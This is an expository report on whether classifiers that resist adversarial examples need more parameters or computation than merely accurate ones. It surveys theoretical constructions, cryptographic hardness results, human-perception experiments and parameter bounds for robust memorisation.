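# Whether robust classifiers must be more complex than merely accurate ones

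## What robust, accurate and complex mean for a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Even a classifier that is very accurate on unaltered inputs can fail on these. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. The network labelled 93.81% of new photographs correctly, but it labelled none correctly when an attack could shift each colour value by up to about 8 steps out of 255.

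One of several explanations researchers give for why robustness is hard to achieve is that it requires a larger network. A simple boundary might separate cats from dogs, but one that also keeps its distance from every cat and dog might have to bend much more, and a small network may be unable to produce it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, concluded from their experiments that withstanding strong attacks takes a significantly larger network than classifying unaltered inputs does. Proving or testing such a claim first requires defining "robust" and "large".

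### Standard error and robust error

Write x for an input, which is a list of d numbers such as pixel values, y for its correct label, and f for the classifier. Inputs and labels come in pairs from some probability distribution. Then

standard error of f = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ]

robust error of f = Pr[ f(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ ]

Standard accuracy and robust accuracy are one minus the corresponding errors. The number δ is the perturbation radius, the largest change the adversary may make. The adversary can always leave the input unchanged, so robust error is never below standard error. It can be much higher, because a single misclassified x′ within δ of x counts as a failure at x, even if the classifier is right on almost every other point nearby. Resistance to random noise, which ordinary training achieves fairly easily, is therefore a poor guide to resistance to an adversary.

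The bars ‖·‖ denote a norm, which measures the size of a change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the adversary may change every coordinate by up to δ. Under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change may be at most δ, so a large change to one pixel limits how much the others can change. The same δ therefore allows much larger changes to an image under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2. A CIFAR-10 photograph has d = 3,072 coordinates, and an ℓ∞ adversary with δ = 0.031 (pixel values running from 0 to 1) can move it an ℓ2 distance of up to about 1.7.

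The usual way to get a robust network is adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem over the network's weights θ:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖u‖ ≤ δ of loss(θ, x + u, y) ]

The inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization trains the classifier against it. In practice, projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the allowed set, and repeats. Training then updates the weights on the altered image as if it were an ordinary training image.

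PGD finds a bad perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one, so it can overestimate robust accuracy. For one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Yang and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 43.51% under PGD and 42.11% under a stronger attack. The network's robust accuracy on its training photographs was about 93%. Such a gap can widen late in training, when robust test error rises while robust training error keeps falling. Researchers call this pattern robust overfitting.

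### What can count as complexity

Capacity is the general word for the complexity of a classifier or a class of classifiers. It has no single measure, and a theorem about one measure does not automatically hold for another.

The most familiar measure of complexity is the number of parameters, p. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, count every weight and bias, including zeros. A network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 units and a single output has 785 × 100 + 101 = 78,601 parameters. Others count only the nonzero weights, which can give a much smaller number for the same network.

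Circuit size is the number of elementary operations a classifier needs. For example, deciding whether a string of d bits has an odd number of ones takes d − 1 two-input gates. Running time is a closely related measure that counts the steps a computer takes. A rule that only looks up the first coordinate runs in one step, however long the input is.

VC dimension is a property of a class of classifiers rather than of a single classifier. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3 because they can split three points (not in a row) in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen. For ReLU networks with p parameters, whose units pass on positive signals and output zero for negative ones, the VC dimension is at most of order p². Theorists can therefore turn results about labelling points into results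 about the number of parameters. This bound does not hold for every class of functions. The functions sin(ωx) have only one adjustable parameter, ω, but their signs can label arbitrarily large sets of points in every way.

The Lipschitz constant L of a function measures how fast its output can change as its input moves. The function 3x has L = 3. Many classifiers compute a real number and report its sign. If that number is m at some input, no perturbation smaller than |m|/L can change the sign. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) uses L as its measure of robustness. This measure is strict, because L is large even if the function is steep only far from the data, where an adversary limited to small perturbations cannot reach.

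Theorems about size also specify what the classifier must achieve on its n training examples. Interpolation means fitting the training labels exactly, or at least more closely than the true function can, because the labels are noisy. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label given the input. Suppose labels are +1 or −1 and a random tenth of them have the wrong sign. Then σ² = 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and a function whose average squared training error is well below 0.36 on a large sample must be fitting individual mistakes. Robust memorisation is stricter, requiring the classifier to give the right label at every training point and at every point within δ of one.

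Bubeck and Sellke's theorem also needs an assumption about the inputs, isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant stays close to its average on nearly all of them. In symbols,

Pr[ |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ] ≤ 2·exp( −d·t² / (2c·L²) )

where c is a constant belonging to the distribution. With c = 1, L = 1 and d = 784, the chance of landing 0.2 or more from the average is below about three in ten million. Uniform distributions on high-dimensional spheres behave like this, as do suitably scaled Gaussians.

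### Data, computation or capacity

Perhaps no robust classifier exists in the first place. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task on which high accuracy rules robustness out. For images, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, set that possibility aside on the ground that people seem to classify images robustly. He then separated three hypotheses about why training fails to find a robust classifier that does exist:

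- learning a robust classifier takes more data than learning an accurate one;
- learning it takes more computation;
- the robust classifier itself has to be more complex, so it takes more capacity.

This report is about the capacity hypothesis, which concerns whether a class of networks contains a robust classifier at all, while the data and computation hypotheses concern the difficulty of finding one. If the class contains none, unlimited data and computing time will not produce one. Nakkiran gave what he believed were the first tasks on which the capacity hypothesis provably holds.

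Evidence that robustness is "hard" in one of these senses does not by itself support the other two, and there are counterexamples in several directions. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, in *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020), studied tasks that some linear classifier solves with zero robust error. The number of examples needed for standard learning does not depend on the dimension d, while the number needed for robust learning grows in proportion to d. Yet a linear classifier has d + 1 parameters whether it is robust or not, so robustness on these tasks requires more data but no more capacity.

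Computation can also be the only obstacle to learning a robust classifier. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) showed that if a finite list of candidates contains a robust classifier for each version of a task, the number of examples needed to pick out a good one grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, though searching the list may take exponential time. They then built a task for which a modest number of examples is enough in principle, but any algorithm that learns by querying statistical averages of the data, as most standard learning methods do, needs exponentially many queries.

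That still leaves open whether the robust classifier on such a task can run efficiently. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, settled this for tasks they constructed, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, the minimal assumption of cryptography). The inputs are strings of m bits. There is an efficient classifier that withstands changes to up to m/8 bits, and a non-robust classifier is easy to learn, but no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier that beats guessing by a useful margin. They doubt that image recognition involves such a task, because any such task would yield a one-way function, and it would be odd to get cryptography out of image recognition.

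The later evidence is harder to interpret for two reasons. First, "efficient" in these results means polynomial time, which is very coarse. A robust classifier with d times as many parameters as a standard one still counts as efficient, even though d is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Second, Nakkiran noted that the hypotheses can overlap in practice. A small robust network might exist that gradient-based training never finds. If small networks fail in an experiment and large ones succeed, the result fits the capacity hypothesis, but it fits equally well with large networks being easier to train.

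### Why separated classes always have a robust classifier

Let A and B be the sets of all inputs belonging to two classes, and let s, the half-separation, be half the smallest distance between a point of A and a point of B. A robust classifier exists if the robustness ratio ρ = δ/s is below 1. If ρ is above 1, some input lies within δ of both an A-point and a B-point, and whatever label it gets is wrong for one of them. At ρ = 1, Kim and colleagues show for finite datasets that no continuous function can classify robustly. Only the ratio matters, because multiplying all inputs by a constant scales δ and s equally, and a network can compensate by rescaling its first-layer weights, without extra parameters.

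For ρ below 1 one can write a robust classifier down. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, give this version, adapted from one by Yang and colleagues:

f(x) = ( dist(x,B) − dist(x,A) ) / ( dist(x,A) + dist(x,B) )

Here dist(x,A) is the distance from x to the nearest point of A, and the sign of f is the predicted class. f equals 1 on A and −1 on B.

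To bound its Lipschitz constant, take two inputs x and x′. Write a and b for the distances from x to A and to B, and a′ and b′ for those from x′. Putting the two values of f over a common denominator gives

f(x) − f(x′) = 2(b·a′ − a·b′) / ( (a + b)(a′ + b′) )

The bracket b·a′ − a·b′ equals b(a′ − a) + a(b − b′). Moving from x to x′ changes the distance to any set by at most ‖x − x′‖, so the bracket is at most (a + b)·‖x − x′‖ in absolute value. The factor a + b cancels, so f(x) and f(x′) differ by at most 2‖x − x′‖/(a′ + b′). The sum a′ + b′ is at least 2s, because a path from A to B through x′ cannot be shorter than the gap between them. So f has Lipschitz constant at most 1/s. An adversary who starts in A, where f = 1, and moves by less than s lowers f by less than 1, so the sign stays positive. The same argument applies to B. The classifier therefore has zero standard error, and zero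 robust error at every radius below s.

Whether this applies to real images depends on how far apart their classes are. Yang and colleagues measured this distance on four image datasets by searching for the closest pair of differently labelled images under the ℓ∞ norm. They report the full distance between classes, so s is half of each value. The last two columns are calculated from their training-set distances.

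| Dataset | Usual attack radius δ | Smallest gap within training set | Smallest gap, test to training set | s | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 | 0.29 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 | 0.66 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 | 0.06 |

All four ratios are below 1, most of them well below. At these radii, the adversary cannot turn an image of one class into any image of another class in the dataset.

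Yang and colleagues computed these figures after removing three SVHN images, including a duplicate with two different labels, and a handful from Restricted ImageNet. Since s is a minimum over all pairs, a few bad labels can change it greatly, and a single such duplicate would make it zero. The measurements also cover only finite samples, whereas the theorem needs the gap to hold for every input the distribution can produce. An image of a cat outside the samples may be very close to an image of a dog. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that such close pairs must be rare if none appear in the test sets.

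They also checked that ordinary network designs can represent robust classifiers for these images, by training on the test set as well. Robust accuracy reached 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. They know this is not evidence about learning, but it shows that these designs can be robust on the images used to train them. Because the design for each dataset was fixed, the result doesn't show whether a smaller one would have been enough.

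The length of the distance formula doesn't measure the classifier's size either. The formula fits on one line only because the letters A and B stand for whole sets, which are needed to compute it. If A and B are the training images, storing them with their labels takes n(d + 1) numbers, the same count that Bubeck and Sellke give for a smooth function built from stored examples. For MNIST, with 60,000 images of 784 pixels, that is about 47 million. Storing all the images is enough for robustness on the training set, but the construction doesn't show that this is necessary. To cover new images, A and B must contain every picture that could belong to each class, which is too many to store. Li and colleagues point out that the existence of f leaves it unclear whether a neural network of reasonable size can approximate it.

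## Constructed tasks where only large classifiers are robust

Proving that the capacity hypothesis can hold requires a task on which a small classifier is accurate and a large one is robust, but no small one is robust. Nakkiran constructed two such tasks. The first is a vote among weak signals, and it separates linear classifiers from slightly more complicated ones. In the second, the input leaks the label, so a classifier can be accurate without computing a hard function. A robust classifier must compute that function, which makes it exponentially more complex than an accurate one.

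### A vote among 100,000 weak signals

In the voting task, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of the d coordinates of x independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. A single coordinate predicts y with only 51% accuracy, but the sign of the coordinates' sum is a very accurate classifier when d is large.

Take d = 100,000 and suppose y = +1. Each coordinate has mean 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 and variance just under 1, so the sum has mean 2,000 and a standard deviation of about 316. The vote goes wrong only if the sum lands 6.3 standard deviations below its mean, which happens about 1.3 times in ten billion. (Nakkiran prints the mean per coordinate as 0.01. It should be 0.02, and the formulas below use the corrected value.)

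Random noise barely affects the vote. If every coordinate moves by a random amount between −1/2 and 1/2, the standard deviation of the sum rises only to 329 and the error to about six in ten billion. But an ℓ∞ adversary with δ = 1/2 can subtract 1/2 from every coordinate, which lowers the sum by 50,000, to about −48,000, and makes the vote wrong almost every time. Even δ = 0.03 is enough, since it moves the mean of the sum from 2,000 to −1,000.

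Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 before voting makes the vote robust. Every coordinate starts at +1 or −1, so a shift of at most 1/2 cannot change its sign, and rounding recovers the original input. The robust error therefore equals the standard error of the plain vote. The same argument works for any δ below 1.

No linear classifier can imitate the rounding. Let w be its list of weights, so that it outputs the sign of the weighted sum w·x. The worst perturbation lowers y(w·x) by δ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, while the mean of y(w·x) is at most 0.02‖w‖₁. Only luck can make up the difference. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded terms strays from its mean, gives

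robust accuracy ≤ exp( −(δ − 0.02)²·‖w‖₁² / (2‖w‖₂²) )

where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w. Since ‖w‖₁ is never smaller than ‖w‖₂, the right side is at most 0.89 for δ = 1/2, so every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 11%.

Spreading the weight over many coordinates makes things much worse. Suppose k of the weights are 1 and the rest are 0. Then ‖w‖₁²/‖w‖₂² = k, and the bound on robust accuracy shrinks exponentially in k. The standard error is at least 0.49^k, because the classifier certainly fails when all k coordinates are wrong. Nakkiran combined these two facts into a trade-off theorem for classifiers of this form:

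robust error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1, with γ = (δ − 0.02)² / (2 ln(1/0.49))

For δ = 1/2, γ is about 0.16, so a classifier with 1% standard error must have at least 52% robust error. That is a weak statement of what actually happens. Calculating directly from the distribution at δ = 1/2 gives a far steeper trade-off:

| Coordinates summed, k | Standard error | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 51% |
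| 11 | 47% | 4% |
| 101 | 42% | about 0.00005% |
| 10,001 | 2.3% | effectively zero |

Linear classifiers lose nearly all their robustness here long before they become accurate.

Still, the robust classifier is not much bigger. A pair of ReLU units can round one coordinate, because relu(2x + 1) − relu(2x − 1) − 1 equals +1 for x ≥ 1/2 and −1 for x ≤ −1/2. That takes six nonzero weights and biases per coordinate, against one for the plain vote. If zeros are counted too, a fully connected layer of this width has about 2d² parameters, or twenty billion, so the comparison depends heavily on how size is measured. Nakkiran concedes that the example may be unsatisfying, since the "complex" classifier only cleans up its input before voting.

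### When the task itself forces the trade-off

Adversarial training often lowers standard accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to 92.20% standard accuracy in the ordinary way. With adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the same design reached 79.57% standard accuracy and 41.93% robust accuracy. Nakkiran's theorem suggests that such a loss could come from the limits of the classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues had offered a different explanation, based on a task much like the vote.

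In their task, one strong coordinate equals the label y with probability 0.95. Each of the others is weak and drawn from a Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1. With 10,000 weak coordinates and η = 0.03, their average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign alone gives the label with 99.9% accuracy. An ℓ∞ adversary with δ = 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak coordinate from 0.03y to −0.03y.

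No classifier of any size can undo this shift, because the shifted values have exactly the distribution of untouched values from the other class. Suppose a classifier has 1% standard error. The strong coordinate is wrong on 5% of inputs, so the classifier must be right on at least four fifths of those, where it has to follow the weak coordinates instead of the strong one. The adversary then flips the weak coordinates on the 95% of inputs where the strong one is right. These altered inputs look just like ordinary inputs from the other class with a wrong strong coordinate, so the classifier again follows the weak coordinates and is wrong at least four fifths of the time. Its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. In general, the theorem caps robust accuracy at 19 times the standard error when the strong coordinate is 95% reliable.

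In the voting task, a richer classifier can repair a coordinate that the adversary has moved to 0.5, because that value is plainly neither +1 nor −1. In the Gaussian task, the shifted values offer no such clue, so a richer classifier cannot repair them. The classifier that reads only the strong coordinate has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy for every δ below 1, and it is smaller than the accurate classifier. Robustness on this task therefore lowers accuracy but requires less capacity. A trade-off between robustness and accuracy in trained networks could arise in either way, so by itself it is not evidence that the networks are too small.

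### A leaked label and a hard function

Nakkiran's exponential example gives the standard classifier an easy way to cheat. Let g be a function that turns a string of m bits into one bit. Draw a string z at random and set

x = (δ·g(z), z), y = g(z)

The first coordinate is δ if the label is 1 and 0 if the label is 0, so a classifier can get zero error on unperturbed inputs with one comparison.

An adversary with ℓ∞ radius δ can subtract δ·g(z) from that coordinate. The input becomes (0, z) whatever the label, so the classifier has to get g(z) from z. Two inputs with different labels differ in at least one bit of z, so the half-separation s is 1/2, and rounding recovers z when δ is below 1/2. The classifier can then compute g and have zero robust error, but it needs whatever resources computing g requires.

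Nakkiran needs g to be average-case hard, so that computing g takes many steps on nearly every input. A function g is (t, e)-average-case hard if every algorithm that runs for at most t steps gets g(z) wrong on at least a fraction e of all strings z. The algorithms may be randomized and may store any data chosen for the string length, so the definition covers a fixed network however its weights were found. Worst-case hardness would not be enough, because a function could be hard on a few strings and easy on the rest, and a fast classifier could then be robust on almost all inputs.

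Suppose some classifier f has robust error below e. We can then compute g(z) by putting a 0 in front of z and running f. Since the adversary can change x to (0, z), f classifies (0, z) correctly whenever it is robust at x. This procedure therefore errs on less than a fraction e of strings and takes about m more steps than f. If g is (t, e)-average-case hard, f must take more than roughly t steps.

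A counting argument shows that t can be exponential in m. Suppose m = 100 and g is chosen at random from all functions on 100 bits. Any fixed circuit agrees with g on about half of the 2^100 strings. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it agrees on more than a fraction 1/2 + 2^−25 is below exp(−2^51), or about one in 2^(3.2 × 10^15). A circuit with ten trillion two-input gates can be described with about 91 bits per gate (4 for the gate's type and the rest for the sources of its inputs), so there are fewer than 2^(10^15) such circuits. The product of these two bounds is tiny, so for almost every g, no circuit of this size agrees with g on more than a fraction 1/2 + 2^−25 of the strings. Ten trillion gates is roughly enough to run a network with a billion 32-bit weights, whereas the standard classifier needed only one comparison.

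As m grows, the required size grows like 2^(cm) for some constant c. A table with 2^m entries can store any g, so c cannot be much above 1.

One could object that nobody would be fooled by a single suspicious coordinate. Nakkiran's full version removes it. He draws numbers a₁, …, aₘ and b₁, …, bₘ uniformly between 0 and 1 and builds the input from pairs, wrapping around at 1:

(aᵢ, aᵢ + 2δ·g(z)) and (bᵢ, bᵢ + ½·zᵢ), for i = 1, …, m

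Each of the 4m coordinates, viewed alone, is now uniform between 0 and 1. The differences within the a-pairs encode the label, and the differences within the b-pairs encode the string z. An adversary can erase the leak completely by moving each member of every a-pair by δ towards the other, which closes the gap of 2δ between them. The same adversary can change a b-difference by at most 2δ, so the classifier can still tell a difference of 0 from one of 1/2 as long as δ is below 1/8.

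Repeating the leak m times also protects the easy classifier from random noise. Under noise of size up to δ, each a-difference is still at least 2δ with probability 1/2 when the label is 1, but almost never reaches 2δ when the label is 0. A classifier that outputs 1 when at least one difference is that large therefore misses label 1 with probability about 2^−m. So the example reproduces the familiar pattern of a classifier that resists noise but not an adversary. The pairs still look odd to anyone who compares coordinates, because only the single-coordinate distributions match.

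### No efficient robust classifier, or none that can be learned

Degwekar and colleagues adapted the idea to bit strings, with an adversary who flips bits. An input in class 0 is a 0 followed by an encoding of (z, g(z)), and an input in class 1 is a 1 followed by an encoding of (z, 1 − g(z)). The encoding is an error-correcting code that lets a decoder recover the message after the adversary has flipped up to an eighth of the bits. The first bit gives the label, but the adversary can set it to 0, and the classifier must then decode the rest and compare the last bit of the message with g(z). If g is average-case hard for polynomial time, no polynomial-time classifier does usefully better than guessing against this adversary, although a slower one is robust. Like the capacity hypothesis, this result is about whether an efficient robust classifier exists, and it rests on no unproven assumption.

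This construction leaves unclear how the data are generated, because whoever produces the examples seems to need g as well. Degwekar and colleagues solve this with a one-way permutation f, a one-way function that only reshuffles the set of strings. The data source picks z, computes f(z), and attaches a bit that is easy to get from z but hard to predict from f(z). The classifier receives only f(z) and must infer the bit from it. This is a little closer to vision, where a scene produces an image and the viewer must recover the scene, but the result now depends on one-way permutations existing.

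Another of their tasks has no planted leak. Class 0 contains the codewords of a random linear code, and class 1 contains the same codewords with every bit flipped. A classifier can easily separate clean inputs using linear algebra. Under a conjecture about the difficulty of decoding noisy codewords, no efficient classifier can tell the classes apart once an adversary flips a random tenth of the bits. The lack of a planted leak makes this task more natural, but it is less natural in another way, because random noise is enough to defeat the easy classifier, whereas ordinary image networks withstand small random noise fairly well.

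To make a task whose robust classifier is hard to learn, they replace g with a pseudorandom function, which can be computed quickly with a secret key but looks random to anyone without it. The robust classifier is small because it has the key built in. The cryptographic tasks of Bubeck and colleagues also have a small robust classifier, so capacity is not the obstacle in either case.

The "win-win" theorem of Degwekar and colleagues turns a hard learning task into a cryptographic tool, a one-way function. Some classifier for the task must be right on at least 90% of inputs under every allowed perturbation. An efficient adversary must also be able to alter inputs so that no efficiently learned classifier labels more than 60% of them correctly. The robust classifier can tell the adversary's altered class-0 inputs from the altered class-1 inputs, so the two distributions are far apart, but no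 efficient algorithm can distinguish them. Cryptographers already knew how to build one-way functions from such a pair, provided a computer can sample from it efficiently. Public-key encryption also requires a way for anyone to generate fresh examples of both classes and a way to create a task together with its robust classifier.

The adversary in this theorem has to be universal, meaning that the same alterations defeat every learner. An attack such as PGD isn't universal, because it follows the gradients of the particular network under attack. Degwekar and colleagues don't know whether the existence of one-way functions still follows when the adversary may adapt to the learner.

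The proof never uses the running time of the robust classifier. So if images are easy to sample, an image task on which every robust classifier is superpolynomially large would also yield a one-way function, again assuming a universal adversary. Their doubt that image recognition will yield cryptography therefore counts against an exponential capacity gap as well as against hardness of learning. It is not evidence against robust networks needing to be a hundred or a thousand times larger.

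### How much a planted hard function shows

The obvious weakness of the leak task is that its hardness was built in deliberately. Counting shows that almost all functions on m bits are hard, but that is little evidence that the functions separating cats from dogs are. Nakkiran agrees that a function requiring exponential time is unlikely to appear in nature, but replies that g only has to be hard for the classifiers in use, such as neural networks of a particular bounded size. Degwekar and colleagues similarly note that their existence result holds for any pair of "efficient" and "inefficient" classes, as long as g is average-case hard for the first and computable in the second.

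This reply makes the claim more believable but much weaker. If g defeats networks with ten million parameters but not those with a hundred million, the gap is a factor of ten, which one could look for in experiments. But the reply gives no reason to think that photographs contain such a g. Li and colleagues later proved that exponential lower bounds also hold for some linearly separable data, but this result, too, shows only that such distributions exist.

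A small classifier succeeds on the leak task only because of the leak, so removing this fragile feature should make it fail even on inputs that no one has attacked. Tsipras and colleagues removed fragile features in a small experiment on the handwritten fives and sevens of MNIST. They trained an ordinary linear classifier on only the pixels that correlate well with the label. It was more robust than an adversarially trained linear classifier, and adding weakly correlated pixels raised its standard accuracy but made it less robust. Without the fragile pixels, the problem was still easy, though the highest achievable accuracy was somewhat lower, as in their Gaussian task. Separating two digits with a linear classifier is a very easy case, and photographs may behave differently.

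*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) offers a rival explanation that does not require a hard function. Like Nakkiran, Prach and Lampert start from human robustness, but they hypothesize that the obstacle is too little training data. They describe a setting where a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning the robust one takes exponentially many examples. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and similar datasets, the amount of training data was the main factor in robust performance.

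### What human vision says about circuit size

If people classify images robustly, then a robust classifier exists, and the human visual system computes it. The size of that system gives a very loose upper bound on the size required, but it doesn't show whether a small circuit would succeed.

The premise also has to be stated for a particular perturbation size. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of the same picture, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. The alterations came from attacks on neural networks and moved each colour value by at most 2 to 16 steps out of 255. Participants chose the version that the networks scored higher for that category a few percentage points more often than chance. This influence was real but weak, and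 it was measured in a choice between two nearly identical pictures. Under ordinary viewing, people still mostly see the original category.

Larger changes do overturn human judgements. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, allowed perturbations of ℓ2 length 30 on images with 150,528 coordinates. Random perturbations of that size don't change people's answers, and those computed from an ordinary network had almost no effect, but those computed from an adversarially trained network changed about 90% of people's answers in a nine-way choice. They could also steer people to a chosen category 60% of the time (chance is 11%). The same disruption typically took a perturbation about twice as large in people as in the robust networks.

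This result also affects the separation argument. If the correct label is whatever most people report, images of different classes lie within 30 of each other, so s is at most 15 and no classifier of any size can robustly match people's labels at a radius above 15. Human robustness at smaller radii is unknown because, as Gaziv and colleagues point out, nobody can run a white-box attack, which uses full knowledge of a classifier's internals, on a human visual system. The perturbations found so far come from networks used as substitutes for people, and a better substitute might yield smaller ones.

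People and robust networks also seem to compute different functions. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two proposed categories. Each of the four classifiers predicted individual human choices at about chance (48.6% to 51.3%) on the images designed to make it disagree with another. The majority vote of the other participants predicted those choices with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy. Another 17 robust classifiers, not used to make the images, agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Because the images were built to provoke disagreement, these figures exaggerate how often people and robust classifiers differ on ordinary photographs.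 They still show that a network can be robust in the ℓ∞ sense even though its category boundaries differ from people's, so even a good estimate of the circuitry behind human vision would not tell us how large a robust network has to be.

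## How many parameters robustness needs on a training set and on new data

A theorem that applies to natural datasets such as CIFAR-10 needs milder assumptions than a planted hard function. One option is to study robust memorisation, in which a network must correctly label n training examples with half-separation s, along with every point within δ of each example. The number of parameters this requires depends mainly on the robustness ratio ρ, and researchers have worked out much of the answer since 2019. If the network must also be robust on new inputs, the worst-case number of parameters goes from polynomial to exponential.

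### Memorising without robustness

Memorising a training set without robustness takes few parameters. An architecture that can fit every labelling of some n points has a VC dimension of at least n. A ReLU network with p parameters has a VC dimension at most of order p², so p must be at least of order √n. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that about √n parameters are also enough, up to logarithmic factors, in a network only 12 units wide. Connecting d input coordinates takes roughly another d parameters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 coordinates each, so √n + d is about 3,300.

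Such a small network works only because its parameters are extremely precise. Storing arbitrary binary labels for 50,000 images takes 50,000 bits, so a network with √n ≈ 224 parameters would need more than 200 bits per parameter. At the usual 32 bits per parameter, a network would need at least 1,563 parameters.

The network is also fragile because it projects every input onto a line and looks up the label by position. With 50,000 images on one line, a small change to an image can move it to a position with a different label.

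### A box around every example

Robust memorisation takes more parameters than ordinary memorisation. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) and later work by Li and colleagues raised the lower bound on the number of parameters from √n to √(nd) for ρ close enough to 1. Li and colleagues also showed that about nd parameters are enough when ρ is below 1/2. For CIFAR-10, √(nd) is about 12,000 and nd is about 154 million, roughly the number of values in the training images.

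Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, covered every ρ below 1 under the ℓ∞ norm, with a network simple enough to write down. For a training example a whose label y is a positive whole number, let

E(x) = y − ( y / (2(s − δ)) ) · Σⱼ [ relu(aⱼ − xⱼ − δ) + relu(xⱼ − aⱼ − δ) ]

Every point within δ of a lies in a box around a where all the relu terms are zero, so E(x) = y. An example from another class differs from a by at least 2s in some coordinate, so any point within δ of that example differs from a by at least 2s − δ there. The relu terms then sum to at least 2(s − δ), which makes E(x) zero or negative. The network computes one such function per example and outputs the largest value, which is the right label throughout every box.

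This takes (n − 1)(12d + 5) + 2 nonzero parameters, or 1.84 billion for CIFAR-10. Counting the zeros gives about 8.5 trillion, because the network has 2n hidden layers, each up to 3d + 1 units wide. Some of the weights grow without limit as δ approaches s.

Much narrower networks can be enough when ρ is small. Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, related the width w of a network to the largest radius it can guarantee. In the ℓ2 norm, for any w below d, some dataset defeats every network of width w, however deep, if

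ρ > 4,832 · n^(−2/w)

For a fixed ρ, the width has to grow like the logarithm of n, so a network 12 units wide cannot keep a fixed level of robustness as n grows without limit. Logarithmic width is enough when ρ is below about 1/√d.

The large constant makes this lower bound weak at realistic dataset sizes. With n = 50,000 it rules out only widths 1 and 2, and it rules out width 12 only once n exceeds about 10²². The bound describes how width must grow as n becomes very large, but it is little help in estimating the width a network needs for an existing dataset.

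### How the cost grows with ρ

Kim and colleagues combined and improved these results to cover the whole range of ρ under the ℓ2 norm. Their lower bound on the number of parameters has the order of

(ρ²·min(n, d) + 1)·d + min( 1/√(1 − ρ²), √d )·√n

Their upper bounds fall into three ranges. The table sets them beside the lower bound, without constants or logarithmic factors.

| Robustness ratio ρ | Enough parameters | Necessary parameters |
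|---|---|---|
| up to 1/(5n√d) | √n + d | √n + d |
| from there to 1/(5√d) | n·d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2) + d, with a small error | √n + d |
| from there to 1 | n·d²·ρ⁴ + d | the full expression above |

When ρ is in its smallest range, the two bounds match each other and the number of parameters plain memorisation needs, so robustness needs no extra parameters. As ρ grows, the sufficient number rises from √n through n to nd². The necessary number starts to rise only when ρ reaches about 1/√d, so nobody knows whether robustness needs extra parameters for ρ between 1/(5n√d) and 1/√d. Kim and colleagues add in the conference version of their paper that the bounds match across the whole range of ρ when d is comparable to n or larger.

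The "small error" in the middle range is the fraction of each ball around a training example, by volume, where the network gives a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues can make this fraction as small as they like, but not zero, which protects against random noise but not against an adversary. The errors arise because a ReLU network is continuous and cannot jump from one label to another. A network with the same number of parameters makes no errors if its units switch abruptly from 0 to 1.

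### Why the first layer has to be wide

The term ρ²·min(n, d)·d in the lower bound comes from a dataset with one training example at the origin and d examples of the other class at the unit vectors e₁, …, e_d (each has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere). The classes are a distance 1 apart, so s = 1/2 and δ = ρ/2.

A single unit that sums all the coordinates separates the classes, since the sum is 0 at the origin and 1 at every other example. But an ℓ2 adversary can change this sum by δ√d = ρ√d/2, so the unit is robust only for ρ below 1/√d. Like Nakkiran's vote, it is vulnerable because many tiny changes can add up to shift the total.

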